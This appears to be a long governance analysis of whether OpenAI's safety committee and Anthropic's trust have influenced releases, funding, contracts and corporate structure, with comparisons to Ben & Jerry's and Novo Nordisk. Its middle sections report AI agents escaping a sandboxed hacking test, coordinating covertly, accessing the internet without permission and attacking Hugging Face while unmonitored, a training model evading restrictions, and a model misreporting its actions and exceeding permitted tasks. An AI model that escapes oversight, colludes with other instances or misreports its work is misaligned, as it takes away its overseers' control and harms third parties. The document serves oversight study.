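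Managers did what the SSC asked, so it may never have had to use its power to halt a release. Its questions may have mattered more than its formal requests. If the SSC often had to ask for more data at the last stage, managers were often bringing it models without all the data it wanted, and it was at least reading closely enough to notice what was missing.

The effect of the delays is much less clear, because Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. A delay could have been a week's wait for test results or a month in which engineers rebuilt a safeguard. Some of the delays may also have happened before October 2025, when the committee did not yet have its contract with the commercial company.

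Kolter's figure of two is probably reliable. He was under oath, and inventing formal requests would have been risky because OpenAI's files should contain any real ones. He did have reasons to present the committee as effective, since he chairs it and OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had turned a charity into a business. A nonprofit that could hold up products helped OpenAI's case.

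His statement that he had met no pushback deserves less weight because managers have little reason to resist a request that delays them by a few days. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 faced a revolt because they threatened much more. Nobody knows how OpenAI would respond if the SSC tried to delay the release of a finished and very profitable model by six months.

The SSC also let many releases through, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A watchdog group said this release broke California's AI safety law, but OpenAI disputes that. Kolter's testimony is consistent with the SSC having delayed the model, approved it quickly or hardly discussed it.

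### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure since the SSC gained its present powers came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The failure did not involve a release. About 1,200 agents (separate instances of the models, each working on its own task) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of them took part in the attack, which involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend.

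The timeline below draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents in a training run begin to leave one another messages on an internal server |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| June 27 | Responders trace suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
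| July 4 to 7 | The agents' activity brings the server down; staff find signs of a compromise, rebuild the server and restart the evaluations |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories |
| July 16 | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| July 19 to 21 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it links them to the attack on July 20 and tells the public the next day |

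OpenAI has not disclosed what the SSC knew before the attack, but its report makes it unlikely that the committee knew much. One team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the server failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so a committee of part-time directors probably did not either.

That only partly excuses the committee. By July 5, responders had found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. A company could reasonably be expected to tell its safety committee about that before restarting the same kind of test two days later.

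The committee, which oversees safety processes, could also have found the weakness without any warning by asking which tests OpenAI was not monitoring. OpenAI had programs that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The committee may have asked about unmonitored tests, but if it did, OpenAI did not make a change in time.

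OpenAI (2026) first wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later report dates the alert to July 19, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. Both statements can be true, but the first made OpenAI look quicker than it was.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have." Metz and Stone quoted the "could have" wording in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

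After the attack, OpenAI often mentioned the SSC. On July 21, it said that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on new controls and that the SSC was overseeing its review. On July 23, co-founder Greg Brockman avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The next day, a spokesperson again pointed to the SSC's oversight, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that it would review the results with the SSC and its internal Safety Advisory Group.

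The final report ends by saying that the investigation and the fixes had been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes." It describes the SSC's general role there, but not what the committee concluded or whether it required anything. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, had the separate task of assessing how the models behaved. The public therefore knows that the company informed the committee after July 21, but not whether the committee changed any part of the response.

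### The training pause in August

After the attack, OpenAI first stopped research uses in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. This was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

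OpenAI wrote that the work had caused significant cost and delay, so the pause was a commercial sacrifice. But it is hard to credit the SSC with the pause, because OpenAI explained it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and again eight days later without mentioning the committee in either post.

There are at least two other explanations. The attack would have alarmed the managers of any company. OpenAI may also have been following an existing rule. On August 7 it had found that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and Fortune reported that the company's Preparedness Framework had already committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," although its own post listed the attack first of the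 two developments that had made the work urgent.

If the SSC did demand the pause, it was asking the company to keep an existing promise. The demand could still have been useful, because companies are most likely to break such promises when keeping them is expensive. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee enforced the rule or managers followed it unprompted.

In August OpenAI also began to clarify who can stop a training run and who can approve a restart. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. A part-time committee could check whether staff do this, but could not do it itself.

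On September 20 a research model in training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had designed the run to be offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert counted as severe, staff took far longer than the new rule allowed. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

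### The launch that OpenAI shelved

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do.

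This decision is the best public example of OpenAI withholding a model from customers for safety reasons. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes the decision as the company's own.

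The SSC may have had nothing to decide, because its veto matters only when managers want to launch, and here they had decided not to. The only public evidence connecting that decision with Paul Christiano's arrival on the committee is that he joined 19 days earlier.

OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to hold the model back. Customers who let an AI model work on their code need to know what it did, and they could lose trust in OpenAI if the model misreports its work. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. An engineer who cared only about sales would also have to balance the two.

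The SSC did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra, which the company had rated Critical for hacking. Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, the model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack other people's software without permission. OpenAI had added safeguards, and the SSC may have judged them sufficient, but its reasons are not public.

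### What Anthropic's trustees learn and approve

Companies often use the word "oversight" for informing a board, consulting it or asking for its consent. At Anthropic, the trustees' rights over releases are mostly rights to be informed or consulted, rather than to give or refuse consent.

In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy of the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of applying the policy, decided whether a model could go ahead. They then had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the directors and the trustees before proceeding.

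The policy gave the trustees a right to be informed. They could have raised objections, but the two executives did not need their agreement. The trust had no AI specialist at the time, so it would probably have needed outside help to find a mistake in the evidence.

The board of directors had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The trustees should therefore have had a chance to comment on the 2026 rewrite, which critics say weakened the policy. But Anthropic could have gone ahead even if every trustee had objected. The votes of the directors elected by the trust would be better evidence of its influence, since those directors had a say in the outcome.

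Anthropic needs the trustees' consent only when it chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports. The trustees can therefore influence who checks the company's claims about a model, but not whether the model goes on sale.

thezvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down the development of frontier models on its own, but only together with the rest of the industry. A trustee who wanted a long delay while competitors carried on would therefore have to argue against the company's strategy as well as its schedule.

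The trustees may have had no part in Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, since the founders had shown similar caution before the trust existed. In the summer of 2022 they chose not to release a working version of Claude, partly because they did not want to start a race. ChatGPT came out a few months later, so the decision probably hurt Anthropic's business a great deal.

### Why influence is hard to infer

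A board can change a decision without acting. If OpenAI's safety team had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it knew the SSC would never accept a model that misreports its own actions, the committee would have caused the delay. Its record would still be empty, as it would be if nobody at OpenAI had considered the committee.

Managers anticipate a board's objections only if they expect it to act on them. Kolter's two requests make it more plausible that OpenAI's managers do this, because staff have seen the committee delay a model. It is less plausible at Anthropic. The trustees there left a board seat empty for months in 2026, which gave managers little reason to fear that the trustees would replace directors over a release.

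Internal documents could settle some of these questions. An email in which a manager postpones a launch because "the committee won't accept this" would be good evidence that managers anticipate the committee's objections. Companies rarely publish such emails, but courts can force their disclosure. The Musk trial produced Kolter's testimony, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may produce records of what the SSC heard and when.

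Another approach is to compare companies, but there are too few to separate the effect of a board from their other differences. Models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests in 2026. OpenAI has a committee that can halt releases, Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, and Meta has no trustee board for its AI models. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because the other two began with an outside vendor's configuration mistakes. That doesn't show that committees make testing more dangerous, since OpenAI may have been testing more capable models.

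The witnesses also had something at stake. Toner's account of Altman's secrecy helps justify her vote to dismiss him, Kolter's account makes his own committee look useful, and Jain works for the company whose restraint she described. Their accounts may still be accurate, but a statement that hurts the speaker's own side deserves more trust. OpenAI's admission that it should have reacted earlier to its agents is credible for that reason, as is Campbell's concession that the model at issue in her testimony did not pose a huge risk, which weakened her criticism of the company.

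When he joined the SSC, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." By that standard, OpenAI deserves some credit for the August pause and the shelved launch, whoever was responsible for them. It deserves much less credit for the committee's two formal requests until someone outside the company can check which models they delayed and what changed during the delays.

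## Have these boards changed decisions about investors, contracts or corporate structure?

Decisions about investors, contracts and corporate structure last longer than a decision to delay a release by a month, because they determine how much money the company must earn and who can overrule its managers. The trustee boards' safety powers cover few of these decisions. The OpenAI Foundation must consent to some changes in the structure of OpenAI PBC, but its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can act only on "safety and security." Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must act through the directors it elects, and the company never expected it to deal with ordinary commercial strategy.

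### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would hire staff for charity work in health care, education and science. The Not For Private Gain coalition concluded that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. The nonprofit's directors supported the plan, although it would have ended their control.

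OpenAI's main reason for wanting to change its structure was money. In a May 2025 letter, its lawyers told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of the structure, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article by a freelance journalist who obtained the letter. The journalist pointed out that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since a round can fill up even if some investors stay away, but then the structure had not stopped OpenAI from raising what it wanted in that round.

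Other investors made their funding conditional on a change in structure. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, led a $40 billion round in March 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive the full amount. SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion if the restructuring failed.

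That spring, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit for permission to submit a brief against OpenAI's restructuring plan. A group of California nonprofits, foundations and unions urged the state's attorney general to halt it, mostly out of concern that the nonprofit would not get a fair price. On April 23, more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware and to OpenAI's nonprofit directors. They argued that giving up control over how OpenAI develops AGI would violate the directors' duty to the public.

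On May 5 OpenAI dropped the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control, but the change was smaller than it sounded. The nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors, but those directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the old structure put the mission first. The nonprofit would also have access to OpenAI's technology but not control over it. SoftBank's finance chief told investors that "nothing has really changed." According to Not For Private Gain, five of the six safeguards it had listed in April were still at risk, and the sixth, the cap on investors' profits, would disappear.

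The strongest terms, which covered safety and security, came only with the final agreements in October. In May, the coalition had proposed that OpenAI write the mission's priority into the charter, but it got this only for safety decisions.

### Who moved the outcome

The attorneys general probably had the most influence. They could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain attributes most of the improvements to their demands. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the PBC's adoption of the OpenAI Charter "one of the key concessions that we got." SoftBank's deadline may have helped them. It was meant to hurry OpenAI, but it also gave the company good reason to settle with its regulators in October rather than risk losing billions of dollars in December.

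It is harder to tell how much the former employees and other advocates contributed. OpenAI reversed itself twelve days after the open letter, but its chair, Bret Taylor, credited talks with the two states. Those talks might have led to the same result without the letter. The advocates supplied legal arguments and specific wording, some of which resembles what the attorneys general obtained. This help could have been very useful to an attorney general's office with a small staff and many other charities to supervise.

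Litigation had a less direct effect. No court ordered OpenAI to change its plan, and the jury in Musk's case found in 2026 that he had sued too late. Still, the company was clearly thinking about Musk, because its lawyers mentioned him nearly twenty times in a 13-page letter meant to answer a coalition of charities. His lawsuit also let the former employees object in court.

The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to defend its control, and there is little evidence that they did. They supported the plan that gave up that control and changed their minds during talks with the states. OpenAI's lawyers assured California that the revised plan was "the product of careful consideration by the Board of the Nonprofit," in a letter that misspelled the names of two of its directors. An anonymous former employee told the journalist who obtained the letter that the board had "a supermajority of Sam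 loyalists." That is the opinion of someone on the other side of the argument, and a loyal director could still have thought that the mission needed more capital.

The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI is the best evidence in the directors' favor. In January 2025 the press reported a stake of about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company depending on the valuation used. The final stake was 26%, worth $130 billion. Part of that increase reflects OpenAI's growth. At the final valuation of about $500 billion, the earlier percentages would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so better terms account for at least $35 billion. The directors may have bargained for these terms, or the attorneys general may have insisted on them. In exchange for its stake, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a good trade, because OpenAI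 has not fully disclosed the caps or the warrant that the nonprofit received.

At OpenAI, state attorneys general preserved some of the nonprofit's control after its own board had been willing to give it up. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement, should the structure make it hard to go public at a reasonable price.

The Foundation's directors may soon face another decision like this. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain asked in September whether OpenAI's 5% would come from new stock, which would dilute every investor, or from existing holdings such as the Foundation's. If the Foundation still owned 26% and supplied the full 5%, it would lose about a fifth of its stake, or nearly $40 billion, while the other investors would lose nothing.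 Most of the directors who would decide for the Foundation also serve the company that would benefit.

### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

Anthropic had long warned about authoritarian governments gaining power through AI, and it had held back from taking money from Gulf states. In July 2025 chief executive Dario Amodei told staff, in a message leaked to WIRED, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He said he was not thrilled that this would probably enrich authoritarian leaders, but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without that capital. In September Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round that valued it at $183 billion, with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors.

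The trust itself had no power to turn an investor away. Under Delaware law a company's board must approve the sale of new shares, so the trustees could have influenced the decision through Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, the two directors they had elected by then. Anthropic does not publish its directors' votes. Two directors could not have refused the money, but the trust had been entitled to elect a majority since the previous November, and that majority could have refused it. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and was well qualified to judge the risks, had become a trustee only a month before Amodei's message.

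Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion in November, after deals with Nvidia and Microsoft. By the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had about $131 billion of it. Having that much cash makes the company more independent, because it does not have to give in to an investor who threatens to leave.

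Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, regardless of how much it uses. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, those payments would come to $25 billion to $36 billion a year. Its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was $35 billion and growing fast, with almost $17 billion of it coming in the last three months. thezvi puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

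Rijo found that Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for its equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. The rate is 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in a "Breach Period," as the agreement calls it.

These contract terms could matter more to safety than many decisions that companies call safety decisions. If the trustees wanted Anthropic to hold back its hacking-capable model for a year, the company would lose the sales, might miss a revenue target that unlocks some of Google's money, and would still owe its cloud bills. Directors who might have accepted the lost sales alone could easily reject a delay that brought all three costs. None of the trust's safety rights gives it a say over such contracts, which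 arguably do more than any shareholder vote to determine how long a delay the company can afford.

Anthropic's trustees may have discussed the company's contracts. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the trustees often attend meetings of the board of directors and advise on policy and safety. Attending lets them object before a vote, which is much more useful than reading about a contract later. But their advice is private, and nobody has shown that it changed the terms of a funding round or a supply contract.

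Anthropic's managers have sometimes turned down business without any visible pressure from the trust. They told investors they had chosen not to build image and video generators, though these would have been "commercially attractive," so they could use the computing power for research and safety (The Straits Times). This is only modest evidence of sacrifice, because focusing on fewer products can also be good business.

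### The two Pentagon contracts

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two laws meant to protect the government's supply chain, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation. Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, the ruling may not have ended the whole dispute.

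Anthropic's refusal is one of the clearest cases of an AI developer accepting a commercial cost for its principles. Amodei defended it publicly. The trustees had no vote on the terms, and the public record doesn't establish that they reviewed them. Two of the three trustees at the time, Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, ran institutions that study foreign policy and security, so the company would have been foolish not to consult them.

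The trust may also have affected the dispute through a board appointment. Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, while the company was arguing with Trump's Pentagon. If the trust did choose him, as loops inferred, it gave the company a director who knew how to deal with the administration. The timing could be a coincidence, because the trust's searches have usually taken many months.

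The trust's right to be notified before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model might also have applied. Anthropic would arguably have transferred Claude if the military ran it on its own computers, but this is less clear if a cloud company hosted it on Anthropic's behalf. At most, the trustees would have learned of the arrangement, without gaining a right to refuse it.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks were collapsing, and said the terms limited surveillance and the use of force. Its trustee board had a better legal basis for stepping in than Anthropic's did. The remit of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee includes deployment, which seems to cover putting a model into military systems. On that reading, the committee could have required stricter limits, and the directors of the public benefit corporation would have had to ignore revenue when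 they voted. On a narrower reading, the committee only checks whether a model behaves as intended, and a customer's lawful use of it is an ordinary business question.

OpenAI has not made public which reading it used. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to reveal whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the contract and had any input. At least one member, Paul Nakasone, could have given it an expert review, since he used to run the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. That career also makes him a less than ideal judge of how far to trust the department's assurances.

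Anthropic, whose trustee board had no power over the contract, refused the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI, whose committee may have had such power, signed. The chief executives' attitudes seem to explain this difference better than the design of the boards, though this is only one pair of cases and OpenAI would say that it got the protections it wanted.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's decision to create the Founder LLC affected the trust more than any contract did. Weinberg and Pau reported on August 18, 2026 that the company was preparing to give its seven co-founders extra votes. Heavy investment had left the founders with small stakes. Amodei owned only about 2%, one of the lowest figures in decades for a founder taking a company public. By comparison, Mark Zuckerberg owns almost 15% of Meta and controls more than half of its votes.

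The sources for that report described the plan as protection from outside shareholders, and the reporters added that Anthropic intended to balance the trust's powers. The resulting board reflects both aims. Investors lost their one seat, because the founders now decide who fills all three seats that the trust does not. The trust also now needs the nominating committee's consent to fill its fourth seat, which it previously controlled alone.

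Creating the founders' share probably did not need the trust's approval, because the Class T share has no vote on general matters and a new share that votes on other seats does not change the Class T share's rights. But the change to the fourth seat reduced those rights, so under Delaware law the trustees probably had to agree to it, unless shareholders used their override, which nobody has reported.

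The change probably also needed the votes of at least two of the three directors elected by the trust. If the 2024 charter's 75% rule for such changes still applied, at least five of the six directors then in office had to vote for it.

If this reasoning is right, the trustees' consent was probably their most important decision about Anthropic's structure, and their reasons are unknown. Their consent was valuable because the company wanted to list within weeks, so they could have asked in return for a rule that certain releases need the board's approval, or a promise that the nominating committee would not leave the seat empty. It is not known whether they asked for anything.

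The trustees may have thought the new voting structure was a good deal. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the company warned investors the structure makes it harder to force an unwanted merger, take over the company or remove directors by shareholder vote. Before the listing, a large enough supermajority of investors could have ended the trust. Now the founders could win every general vote even if a hostile buyer bought every share on the market. Trustees who feared outside investors more than the Amodeis would have welcomed this.

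The founders' share protects the trust if investors want to sacrifice the mission for profit. The trust is weaker if the founders themselves have drifted from the mission, because they influence who fills the fourth seat and, together with employees, can probably overrule the trustees. The trust depends mainly on the company's leaders for protection, although it exists to check them.

### Empty seats at the wrong time

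OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a specific power to delay releases, and its chair could tell a court how many times the committee had formally asked for a delay. Anthropic's trustees have to rely on directors to influence decisions about money, contracts and corporate structure, and those directors can help only if they are in office when a decision comes up. The table shows how many were in office for each decision.

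| Date | What was happening at Anthropic | Trustees in office, out of five | Directors elected by the trust | Other directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | Turn to Gulf investors, $13 billion funding round | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Late February 2026 | Break with the Pentagon | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| March 31, 2026 | Broadcom's $42 billion note agreement takes effect | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| June 1, 2026 | First confidential filing for a stock market listing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
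| August 18, 2026 | Press reports the plan for founders' votes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The trust had no board majority on any of these dates, although it was entitled to one on all of them. If its three directors had voted together against the Broadcom agreement or the listing, and the charter already contained the tie-break rule that loops found in the September version, Amodei could have decided the matter. There is no evidence that they wanted to oppose either. Many people who care about safety would have supported the listing, since Anthropic argues that it needs commercial success to do its research.

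The power to choose directors is in principle broader than the SSC's veto, because directors vote on investors, suppliers and military contracts without first having to show that the question concerns safety. The OpenAI Foundation has this power over the whole PBC board, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, so they would be overruling themselves.

Trustees' power to replace directors also works slowly, and it is much more effective before a decision than after it. Trustees who disliked a cloud contract could replace the directors who voted for it, but the company would still owe the payments, in some cases until the mid-2030s.

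## What do mission boards in other industries show?

Trustee boards at AI developers are only a few years old, so there is little evidence of how they perform in a long conflict. Ben & Jerry's, Novo Nordisk, Reuters and Meta have each given a body outside management the power to protect something other than profit. Each has faced at least one dispute that showed how effective that power was.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

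Unilever, the consumer goods company, agreed to buy the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million (Unilever (2000)). The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had long used the brand for political campaigns, and the sale included terms meant to let that continue. The merger agreement, which Cohen (2022) later filed in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, created a board of 11: seven independent directors who would choose their own successors, two directors named by an investment firm, one named by Unilever, and the chief executive. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing.

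The agreement divided decisions between the board and the owner:

| Subject | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| New products, ingredients, marketing, use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board can block anything it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand |
| Annual business plan | Both, but Unilever if they disagree |
| Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board |
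| Finance and operations | Unilever |

This seems to have worked for about twenty years. In the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the independent directors say they prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept out genetically modified ones. They wrote that to win a lawsuit, but the agreement did let them influence decisions of this kind.

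The relationship broke down after 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which would keep selling in the West Bank. The board sued. According to Just Food, a judge refused to block the sale because Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge ruled this way even though both sides had agreed in 2000 that any breach of the merger agreement would cause irreparable damage. The board and Unilever settled that December, and Unilever promised to respect the board's authority.

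Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever again in November 2024. They allege that it blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and a post that mentioned Donald Trump, and that it forced out a chief executive who cooperated with them. Unilever denies censorship and says he resigned. BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that Unilever also argues the social mission has to stay nonpartisan. The articles of incorporation attached to the merger agreement give that argument some support, since they call the mission "progressive, nonpartisan." A mission board exists to decide questions such as whether criticizing a president by name fits that description, but in this case the owner decided.

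In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum introduced a new code of conduct and a nine-year limit, counting past service, on the terms of Ben & Jerry's independent directors. The limit disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had left by late January, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

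The Ben & Jerry's merger agreement barred the owner, Magnum, from removing independent directors, so Magnum changed the rules on who could be one. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Magnum says the changes follow the agreement and are standard corporate governance. Magnum had also stopped funding the brand's charitable foundation, though it says it remains committed to funding it.

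On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's," according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The merger agreement let individual directors enforce the rules on their own appointment and removal, but it named nobody to enforce the clauses on the social mission. Only the companies that had signed the agreement could enforce those clauses, and Unilever owned all of them. The judge let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

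Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen says the new directors joined improperly, while the company says it is following the merger agreement, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). In September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of creating a toxic culture and steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer calls this a campaign of intimidation over her advocacy for Palestinians, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). No court has ruled on the accusations. The board has five members, according to the latest report, Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. The founders want employees to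 own the company, but Magnum would have to agree and says the brand is not for sale.

Fried and Reiter, the Harvard critics of "mission guardians," named a risk to investors after Ben & Jerry's. The risk is real, and the West Bank decision angered investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund now holds about 3.7% of Magnum. But the owner has won so far. It controlled the budget and the chief executive, and it changed the bylaws to replace most of a board it had promised not to remove.

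Anthropic's trust is better protected than the Ben & Jerry's board because it holds its own share, and the company cannot change that share's rights alone. A similar maneuver is still conceivable, since Delaware law lets a company's bylaws set qualifications for directors, and a rule could exclude the trust's preferred candidates. A court might well strike down a rule aimed at the trust, but the directors at Ben & Jerry's are still waiting for a final ruling on the rule aimed at them.

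### Novo Nordisk and the Danish foundations

In Denmark, a company's guardian is often its controlling owner, an industrial foundation. This is a nonprofit with no owners of its own that holds a controlling stake in a business, usually because the founder permanently gave it the shares. The brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk all have one. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the company's shares but about 77% of the votes, because it holds all of a special class of shares that its charter forbids it to sell. The OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake and its own class of shares, is formally in a similar position.

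In 2025 Novo Nordisk's foundation used its control of the company to replace much of the board. The company was losing ground in weight-loss drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The board preferred a more gradual change, and on October 21 the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. On November 14 shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, including its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, who also became the company's chair.

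The public part of the dispute lasted 24 days and the foundation won completely. OpenAI's nonprofit had just as clear a legal right in 2023 and lost in five days. Unlike OpenAI, Novo Nordisk had no rival offering to hire its entire staff and did not depend on the departing directors' allies for money. Another difference is that the foundation wanted the company to compete harder, as other shareholders did. This was a proper use of the foundation's power, because its charter purposes include providing a stable basis for the company's business as well as funding science and humanitarian work. But the case is weak evidence of whether a foundation would win if it wanted the company to give up revenue.

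Researchers have studied Danish foundations mostly as owners of businesses. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School examined the 300 largest Danish companies in the 1980s and early 1990s and found that the foundation-owned ones did about as well as the others. This surprised economists, who expected managers to become lazy without owners who wanted profits. In later work, Thomsen and his colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often than other companies, borrow less and score higher on an index of long-term behavior in investment, financing and employment. They are also roughly six times as likely to reach the age of 40.

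Selection probably explains some of the difference in survival. A founder is more likely to give a foundation a healthy company than a failing one, so these companies may have lasted longer under any owner. The studies measure profits and longevity, and a company can do well on both while harming people who have no dealings with it. The studies are still good evidence that a company can prosper without profit-seeking owners in control, and whether it can is one of the things investors in AI developers worry about.

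Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They found that companies performed better where there was more "managerial distance," roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the company's management. They attributed this to a separate board's ability to judge the company as an outside owner would. OpenAI's foundation and company boards mostly overlap. The Danish result concerns financial performance, so it doesn't prove that overlap weakens safety oversight, but it makes it harder to argue that a foundation needs to share directors with the company to supervise it well.

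### The Reuters founders share

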